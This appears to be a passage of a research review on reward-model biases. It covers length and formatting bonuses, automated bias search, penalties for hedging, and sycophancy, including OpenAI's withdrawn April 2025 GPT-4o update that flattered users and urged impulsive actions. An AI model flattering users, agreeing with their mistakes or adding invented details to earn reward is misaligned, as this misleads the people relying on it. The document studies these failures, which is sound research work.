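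One of their examples is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48 with a Llama-based reward model. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, so best-of-3 selection among these three versions would return the padded, incorrect one.

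On the hard comparisons, the leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that style could outweigh correctness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of formatting. In the chat portion, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones more than 400, so the answers differ in length and in any useful information the longer one adds, as well as in formatting.

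A similar problem affected the votes on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction that the group behind the leaderboard introduced in August 2024. They added four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models: length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature enters as a normalized version of

(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

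The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length would give one of them a predicted 56% of the votes, and a one-unit advantage in lists about 51%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them. With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

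The small coefficient for lists is consistent with people's strong preference for structured answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their pairs had nearly the same content, so even a slight liking for lists could decide the vote, while Arena's answers come from different models and differ in many other ways. Skew likewise doesn't measure how strongly a reward model favors a feature. A bonus of 0.01 points would produce a skew of 100% on otherwise identical answers, but would rarely change which of 64 real answers ranks first.

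Arena's correction is observational, and LMSYS acknowledges that it may remove credit for substance that comes with length, such as step-by-step reasoning. Later work still uses it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends it to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control for a competing leaderboard.

Reward models seem to favor fewer formats than they did in 2024, at least in the case of one leading model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested seven formats on Skywork-Llama-8B. Across 512 varied prompts, only bold text raised its scores. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, lists also raised them strongly. Lists probably deserve some of that increase, since a how-to guide, like a recipe, suits a numbered list.

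### Searching for biases without a prior guess

All these tests start with a researcher's suspicion about a particular feature. Wang and colleagues wanted to find biases that nobody had thought to test, so they gave the guessing to a language model. Their procedure works through one topic at a time:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
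2. A language model reads the answers and scores and suggests attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring answers. Its instructions don't mention biases, which makes it less likely to repeat familiar ones.
3. Another language model rewrites answers with and without each attribute, changing as little else as possible. The researchers record the average difference in reward score and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute.
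4. The attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge survive, and a language model proposes variations on them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge prefers the response that has it in fewer than half the pairs. To rule out flukes, Wang and colleagues retested the remaining candidates on new prompts, with rewriting models from three different companies. Both the higher reward and the judge's preference against the attribute had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then removed duplicates and attributes that people would not mind, and ran a final test on a third set of prompts with a stricter threshold. Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached this test, and 10 passed.

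Skywork-Llama-8B often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a feature researchers would probably not think to test. The search started with spelling mistakes because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 points on average, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing then raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. The effect appeared in many conversational topics but not all of them.

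A more serious bias appeared when users asked about plausible events that never happened. The search had found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing a brief, uncited quotation from a named official as evidence. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern and tested made-up details in general. Adding specific, subtly false information about the invented event raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the false version in only 15.6% of pairs. Because the added details were false, the higher score is inflation even if quality means only correctness.

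The judge is a language model too, and the prompts are synthetic, so the 10 biases may not all matter to real users. The rewrites may also change more than the intended attribute. But few readers would disagree with the judge about triple spaces and invented facts.

More recent work suggests that such findings extend beyond one reward model or search method. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices and checks them with counterfactual pairs. Using only 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *BiasReducer* (2026) examines the reward model's internals, using a small neural network to learn which attributes affect the score. Reducing the influence of those attributes raised results on three robustness benchmarks by an average of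 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points across five reward models.

### Answers that resemble a particular model's writing

Some features are hard even to describe in words. Fein and colleagues asked whether their five reward models give different scores to answers that resemble the writing of a particular language model, such as one of the Llama or Qwen models. They measured resemblance by how probable each answer is under that model:

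s = log(probability of the answer given the prompt) / length of the answer in bytes

A plain, fluent answer is probable under almost any language model, so they took the value of s under each model and subtracted the median for the other nine models in a panel of ten. If s is −0.50 under one Qwen model and the median for the others is −0.60, the difference is +0.10, and the answer resembles that Qwen model's writing more than the others'.

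They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward score for 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts. For every reward model, the absolute correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 across the ten language models. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Resemblance to one model is therefore associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases (the squares of these correlations). The four newer reward models were about as sensitive to this resemblance as the DeBERTa model from 2023.

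Fein and colleagues think this shows that familiar styles contaminate the rewards, possibly because the preference data contain so much text from the same model families. The correlations alone don't establish that. They pool answers to different prompts, which can mislead just as it can for length, and they don't hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers, a good reward model should give higher scores to answers that resemble them.

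Any undeserved credit for style would matter less in best-of-N. All the answers come from one policy and probably share much of its style, so much of the credit would cancel out. It would matter more when a developer compares answers from different models or chooses which of those answers to train on.

### Why known features give only a lower bound

Suppose we check only length, lists and jargon, and find that at least one of them inflated the scores of 10 of 100 top answers. Checking a fourth feature could raise that count but not lower it, so the true number of answers with inflated scores is at least 10.

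Testing features separately can also miss answers that reach the upper tail only because several small bonuses add up. For example, if the cutoff is 3.0, an answer might score 3.2 with 0.15 points of unearned credit for bold text and another 0.15 for jargon. It would stay above the cutoff, at 3.05, if either bonus were removed, but would fall to 2.9 without both.

The lower bound holds only if the credit for each known feature is undeserved. Counting all the credit for lists in how-to guides as inflation, for example, could make the estimate too high. The bound may be close to the truth if the undiscovered features seldom occur in real answers. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the biases they describe, such as the one for triple spaces, because it so rarely writes text like that.

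Rare features can still determine which answer ranks first, however. Wang and colleagues tested their search by adding artificial bonuses for features such as section headers. It detected them most reliably when the feature was present in a fair share of the sampled answers and absent from a fair share. Missing a feature that nearly every answer has matters little, since it barely affects the ranking. But a feature that occurs in 2% of a policy's answers will appear in at least one of 64 answers about 73% of the time, and with a large enough bonus that answer will rank first.

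## Confident tone: a reward for certainty or a penalty for hedging

An answer can express confidence in at least three ways. It can use emphatic wording, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". It can state the answer without hedging, as in "It's Nouakchott". Or it can end with a number, such as "Confidence: 9" on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers call all three confidence, but findings about one don't necessarily apply to the others.

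Distinguishing a reward for certainty from a penalty for hedging requires comparing emphatic, plain and hedged answers to the same prompt. Scores only rank answers to the same prompt, so a gap between plain and hedged answers could come from either one. A reward model that rewards certainty should score emphatic answers above plain ones. One that only penalizes hedging should score emphatic and plain answers about equally, and hedged answers lower. The first would train a policy to add claims of certainty, while the second would only train it to stop hedging.

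### Plain, emphatic and hedged wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, made this comparison with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five reward models Fein and colleagues later tested. The questions were about the capitals of countries, and each reply began with one of 30 common openings. Zhou and colleagues also showed such openings to 25 people in a trivia game and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

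| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model penalized expressions of doubt. It also scored emphatic openings 3.2 points below plain ones, although people trusted the two about equally.

The order of these scores is more reliable than their size, because the replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", that stopped before naming the capital. A reward model trained on complete answers may give odd scores to fragments.

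To find the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and emphatic wording appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. In pairwise comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than emphatic ones, so the labels show no preference for emphasis either.

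The preference in the labels is also small. If "9%" means nine percentage points, plain texts beat hedged ones by 54.5% to 45.5%, which is a bonus of about 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model's gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.9 points. The fragments may explain much of the difference between 0.18 and 5.9, but Singhal and colleagues also found that scores depended on length far more than the labels did.

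Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty. Their counts don't establish this because they don't control for content, so the hedged texts may simply have been worse.

### How assertive wording hides errors from raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone changes what raters notice. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

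| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

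Only about 60 of the 300 checked answers were in each of the five styles, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% in the researchers' own figures could be chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may explain the rise. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers is too large to be chance. Raters who miss an error cannot mark an answer down for it, so a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score some confident mistakes too highly.

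A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers. Quality and perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that the causal direction is unclear, because good answers may also seem more assertive. Cautious answers received the lowest ratings, while assertive ones did only slightly better than the default, which again suggests that raters penalized doubt more than they rewarded emphasis.

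Some of that penalty was deserved. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious said it didn't know the drink and described ordinary gin instead. The instruction to be cautious also raised the rate of outright refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error comparison, but the remaining answers could still be unhelpful.

### Confidence stated as a number

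Adding a confidence score to an answer can change how confident it appears without changing the rest of its wording. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answer pairs from RewardBench and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then compared two copies of each answer that differed only in the attached score, a random number from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other.

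The version with the higher number tended to score higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had a high number and the better answer had a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than before. Every reward model tested favored high numbers to some degree. The effect was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a number, so it may matter less in ordinary chat.

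This result is often described as a bias towards high confidence, but it could also be a penalty for doubt, since a score of 0 to 3 expresses doubt. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it doesn't compare either version with the same answer without a number. It does show that the reward models failed to use the number sensibly. A high number should raise the score of a good answer and lower the score of a bad one, but both scored better with a high number than with a low one.

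Leng and colleagues also measured how training affects calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, using six sets of questions and two prompting methods. Their summary is that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but for Llama 3 the error fell in 9 of their 12 tests, probably because accuracy usually rose along with stated confidence.

Calibration error was higher than after ordinary RLHF in 9 of 12 tests when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence number, which the reward model scored along with the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the error for direct answers was 0.21 before training, 0.17 after ordinary RLHF and 0.22 after RLHF with confidence numbers. Accuracy was about 77% in both trained versions, so the difference between them came from the confidence numbers.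 The pattern was less clear for Mistral, the other model trained.

### Hedged correct answers against direct wrong ones

Fein and colleagues tested hedging with complete answers. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four collections of questions covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A reward model that can do the task, they argue, should rank the possibilities in this order:

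correct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong

A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The table below shows the results for the five reward models. The first two columns are averages over the four collections. The third shows how much less often the correct answer outscored a direct wrong answer when the correct answer contained a hedge.

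| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Fall in accuracy from hedging, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options), where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

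Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the five reward models on RewardBench 2, chose the correct answer about 73% of the time when both answers were direct, but only 46% when the correct one was hedged. This is inflation even if quality means only correctness, because many wrong answers score higher than right ones once a single phrase of doubt is added to the right ones.

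The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell the least, but it started at about chance level and had little to lose. The model scored hedged wrong answers higher a third of the time, so its penalty for hedging is much less consistent than the 5.9-point gap for unfinished openings suggests. The larger falls in the newer models show that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better treatment of uncertainty.

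The test's main weakness is that it uses only one hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" may sound especially out of place in an answer to a school mathematics problem, and a more specific statement of doubt might lower the score less. But that can't explain why a wrong answer should score higher without the hedge.

Fein and colleagues tested stated confidence separately. They attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer, recorded which version each reward model scored highest, and checked whether this matched the model's ability to pick that answer from the options. The rank correlation was 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.271 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.182 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.068 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.001 for DeBERTa. These correlations are low, so the label a reward model favors is at best a weak guide to whether it can pick the correct answer.

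Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest of these correlations but one of the largest penalties for hedging. A reward model can therefore handle confidence labels relatively well and still penalize hedged sentences heavily.

### When directness deserves its credit

One objection is that confidence often does signal knowledge. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots from 2023 multiple-choice exam questions and found that 53% of emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. A judge who couldn't check the answers would be right to favor emphatic ones.

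We can estimate how large this bonus should be. Suppose an emphatic and a hedged answer to the same question have these chances of being correct, independently of each other, and exactly one of them is correct. The emphatic answer is then the correct one with probability

(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.47) ≈ 0.71

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a bonus of about 0.87 points when the judge has no other information. The bonus should shrink as the judge gets better at checking the answers directly. It also applies only to comparisons between different answers. If two responses both name Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, they are equally correct even if one adds "I'm not entirely sure."

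Directness can also be useful in itself, since a reader who gets a correct answer without a hedge doesn't have to spend time checking it. Suppose a direct correct answer is worth 1 to the reader, a hedged correct answer 0.6, a hedged wrong answer −0.2 and a direct wrong answer −1. These invented values follow the order that Fein and colleagues propose. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the direct version is worth this much more than the hedged one:

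0.4p − 0.8(1 − p)

The first term is the benefit of not hedging a correct answer, and the second is the harm from not hedging a wrong one. The total is positive when p is above two thirds. The direct version should score 0.28 higher than the hedged version if the answer has a 90% chance of being correct, 0.16 lower if the chance is 53%, and 0.42 lower if it is 32%.

The threshold depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. If hedging makes a correct answer less useful by a and a wrong one less harmful by b, directness deserves credit when p, the chance that the answer is correct, is above b/(a + b). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same logic to a model that can decline to answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, which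 the paper suggests for homework help, the threshold is 50%. With λ at 100, for medical diagnosis, it is 99%.

Confident mistakes may also do lasting harm. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues included five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20 questions. In later rounds, when the wording matched correctness again, players correctly chose whether to rely on an answer only 86% of the time. After a similar run of hedged correct answers, they recovered to 98%. This suggests that b should often be larger than a, which raises the threshold.

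By this standard, a reward model should favor the direct version only when the answer is likely enough to be correct. The results of Fein and colleagues allow a rough check, because they separate the questions a reward model got right from those it got wrong when neither answer was hedged. On questions it got right, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection. On questions where it had scored a wrong answer higher, the range was still 87% to 100%. Its preference for directness therefore depends very little on which answer it ranks as more likely to be correct.

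A reward model can do better, as AllenAI-Llama-8B did on PlausibleQA. It favored the direct version in 85% of cases when it got the question right and 24% when it got it wrong. But on mathematics, it favored the direct version in more than 99% of cases, whether it was right or wrong.

Fein and colleagues produced a similar pattern in other models by finding the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates hedged from direct answers and removing it. For Skywork-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, the direct version went from winning 99% of the time to 74% when the model had the question right, and from 87% to 23% when it had it wrong. The result was weaker on mathematics, where after the correction the direct version won 60% of the time when the model was right and 51% when it was wrong.

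How much a penalty for hedging changes which answers score highest depends on how often the policy hedges. When Zhou and colleagues gave chatbots a standard exam prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained emphatic or hedged wording. If 60 of 64 answers are plain, the penalty can push the other four down, which would remove honest expressions of doubt from the top, but it cannot change the order of the 60. A policy that rarely hedges also cannot become much more confident by dropping hedges, which may be why Lamparth and colleagues, training with Skywork-Llama-8B, saw expressed confidence rise only when they added a length penalty.

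## Agreement with the user and flattery

A reader can tell from the answer alone whether it sounds confident, but agreement also depends on the prompt, because the same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another.

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several kinds of behavior. The simplest is agreement with a user's stated answer, as when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot confirms it. A chatbot can also endorse the user's conduct, for example by approving of a plan to quit a job without notice. Another kind is praise for the user or their work, which need not take a position on anything the user has said.

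Agreement is harder to classify than length because it is right when the user is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, deal with this by separating agreement from error. They write A for how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, from 0 to 1, whether or not the stance is true. They then measure sycophancy only on prompts where it is false:

sycophancy of a policy = average of A over prompts in which the user is wrong

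Without that restriction, users who are right would hide a bias towards agreement.

The definition is hard to apply to conduct, because there may be no fact that settles whether a user was right to skip her sister's wedding. Praise is easier to test. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. Feedback on the same text was more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, so the text's quality cannot explain the difference.

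### What the preference labels reward

To find out whether human labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a collection of human comparisons published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fit a regression that predicts the human choice:

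P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum over features of effect × difference)

The difference is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data correctly predicted about 72%, so the 23 features account for most of what was predictable.

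Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24 points. Truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal.

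The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. The feature also covers more than sycophancy. For example, an answer that gives a vegetarian the meatless recipes she asked for matches her preferences and should win the comparison.

Later work suggests that much of this preference is deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines hh-rlhf and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers validate the user somewhat more on average, but ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. On endorsement of conduct, it cites two studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets, and the other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships.

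The choice of rater may also matter. A rater can favor an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they don't test this.

Replacing human judges with language models may increase the reward for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

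### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings of answers to their own messages. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, so the problem went well beyond agreement with factual mistakes.

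The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A modest change in how the two signals are weighted can reverse a ranking. Suppose an honest criticism beats a flattering answer by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 3 points on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the criticism is ahead by 0.6 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is behind by 0.2, and training will push the policy towards flattery.

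A thumbs-up is also weaker evidence than a comparison between answers. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan usually hasn't seen the criticism that another answer would have offered.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also generally looked good, although none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later withdrew the update, a decision that makes sense only under a stricter standard of quality than users' first impressions.

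It isn't clear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information.

### Persuasive agreement against the truth

A direct test is to have a user state something false and see which reply a reward model scores higher. Sharma and colleagues did this with 266 misconceptions and the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each misconception, they compared a convincing reply that agreed with the user with two truthful replies, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained the mistake.

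The agreeing reply beat the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the correction with an explanation, but it won about 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated as most likely to be true.

The 95% is a poor measure of a preference for agreement because the bare correction was also shorter and less informative. The 45% is a better measure, although the agreeing replies had an advantage there too. A related reward model had scored each of them highest out of 4,096 attempts, and the researchers describe no such selection for the corrections. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4,096 is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The comparison therefore shows that an exceptionally high-scoring agreeing reply can compete with a good correction, but not that a typical one can.

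Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the agreeing replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels from people who cannot check the facts are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Wrong suggestions on questions the reward model can answer

A reward model may score a false answer highly because it cannot identify the correct one. Fein and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by taking the four question sets from their hedging test and keeping only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12", and recorded how often the reward model favored the suggested answer.

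| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Each time a reward model favored a wrong answer that matched the user's suggestion, it had ranked the correct answer first just before the suggestion, so agreement alone had raised the wrong answer above the correct one.

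The second column should be 100%, because a correct suggestion gives the reward model no reason to change its ranking. The shortfall is a sign of unstable rankings. DeBERTa dropped the correct answer in about 40% of cases where the user had endorsed it. Many of its original successes were probably due to chance, so its 63% may partly reflect unstable rankings. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never dropped a correct answer that the user had endorsed, so its 58% is much better evidence of a bias towards agreement.

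How often the models accepted wrong suggestions also varied by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted them on 27% of the factual questions in PlausibleQA and 76% of the grade-school mathematics problems, and Skywork-Llama-8B on 12% and 51%. Four of the five models did so most often on mathematics, even though errors are easiest to demonstrate there.

### When agreement serves the user

Deferring to the user can improve accuracy. Suppose a question has four options and users' suggestions are right half the time. The suggested option has a 50% chance of being correct, while each of the others has about 17%. A judge with no other information should favor the suggestion over any other option by three to one, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

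A sensible judge would add this bonus to the evidence it already had. The suggestion would then overturn another option's lead of half a point but not a lead of 3 points, and sometimes the overturned answer would have been right. The target of 0% that Fein and colleagues set for wrong suggestions is too strict, because their filter keeps questions that a reward model got right by a narrow margin or by luck. Still, rates of 50% to 76% on school mathematics, from models that had ranked the correct answer first, are hard to explain as a sensible use of weak evidence.

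The filter used by Fein and colleagues addresses this objection best, although imperfectly. The misconception test and the experiments of Shapira and colleagues use only prompts in which the user is wrong, so agreement is never accurate, but the reward model may not detect the error. The regression on human labels also includes users who are right.

None of these tests covers the other ways agreement can help. Someone who has just lost a job may need reassurance more than an assessment of what went wrong, and someone asking about two paint colors may only want support for a choice they have already made. Agreement may deserve a higher score in such cases. To show otherwise, researchers would have to ask users later whether the answer had helped them.

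### Why removing one direction removes both kinds of agreement

Fein and colleagues tried to correct agreement in the same way as hedging. They averaged the reward model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, over answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and over answers that disagreed, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

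corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The table shows how often the reward models accepted suggestions before and after this correction, averaged equally over the four question sets. The last column covers questions that the reward model originally got wrong, where a correct suggestion can help.

| Reward model | Accepts wrong suggestion after being right | Accepts right suggestion after being wrong |
|---|---|---|
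| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

The correction reduced harmful agreement by about 6 points on average and helpful agreement by about 24. In one case it increased harmful agreement, with AllenAI-Llama-8B accepting 89% of wrong suggestions on mathematics, up from 76%.

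Suppose the score is the reward model's own assessment of an answer plus a bonus of 1 point for agreeing with the user. If the two answers are 0.8 points apart before the bonus, the lower-scoring one moves into first place when the user suggests it, whether it is wrong or correct. Removing the bonus would therefore prevent some errors but also lose some corrections.

To remove only the harmful part, the correction would need something in h that distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find it. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Scores were between 0.81 and 1.00 for separating hedged from direct answers, but between 0.49 and 0.77 for separating agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. Because the two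 kinds of agreement are hard to separate linearly, a single direction mostly captures what they have in common. The highest score for agreement, 0.77, came from Skywork-Qwen-8B, which also deferred to wrong suggestions least often.

The loss may be acceptable if the reward model is accurate. If Skywork-Llama-8B got three quarters of the questions right and users' suggestions were right half the time, its 5-point gain and 13-point loss would roughly cancel out. Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction, which lowers the scores of agreeing answers only when the user is wrong. In theory, this stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell during training when the user is wrong.

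### From choice rates to the highest-scoring answers

The percentages so far come from choices among a few prepared answers. As with hedging, the effect on a policy's highest-scoring answers also depends on how often the policy produces answers that agree with or flatter the user.

If a reward model scores agreeing with a mistaken user exactly 1 point higher than correcting them, KL-penalised training with β = 0.5 can greatly increase agreement. A policy that initially agrees 20% of the time would agree 65% of the time at the training optimum, while one that starts at 1% would reach only 7%.

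For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula:

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than that answer, and Cov is the covariance over the policy's answers to the prompt. When N is 64, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.99^63, or 0.53, while one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.001. Whether agreement increases therefore depends almost entirely on which answers score in the top few percent.

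How often a reward model scores an agreeing answer above a correction does not determine whether selecting high-scoring answers will increase agreement. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a mistaken user, and all of them score 1. Of the corrections, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 3. An agreeing answer then beats a correction in 95% of comparisons and has a higher average score. With best-of-4, the selected answer agrees with the user 85% of the time, up from 50% without selection. With best-of-64, it agrees only 20% of the time, because the sample usually contains an excellent correction. The opposite can also happen if a reward model usually scores corrections higher but gives its highest scores to a few persuasive falsehoods.

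In practice, average scores seem to predict whether sycophancy rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N to a policy's own answers, sycophancy rose with N on these prompts and fell on the others.

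This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. They sampled up to 32 answers per prompt and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among them. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. They were still more sycophantic than the answers the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes and biased feedback both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

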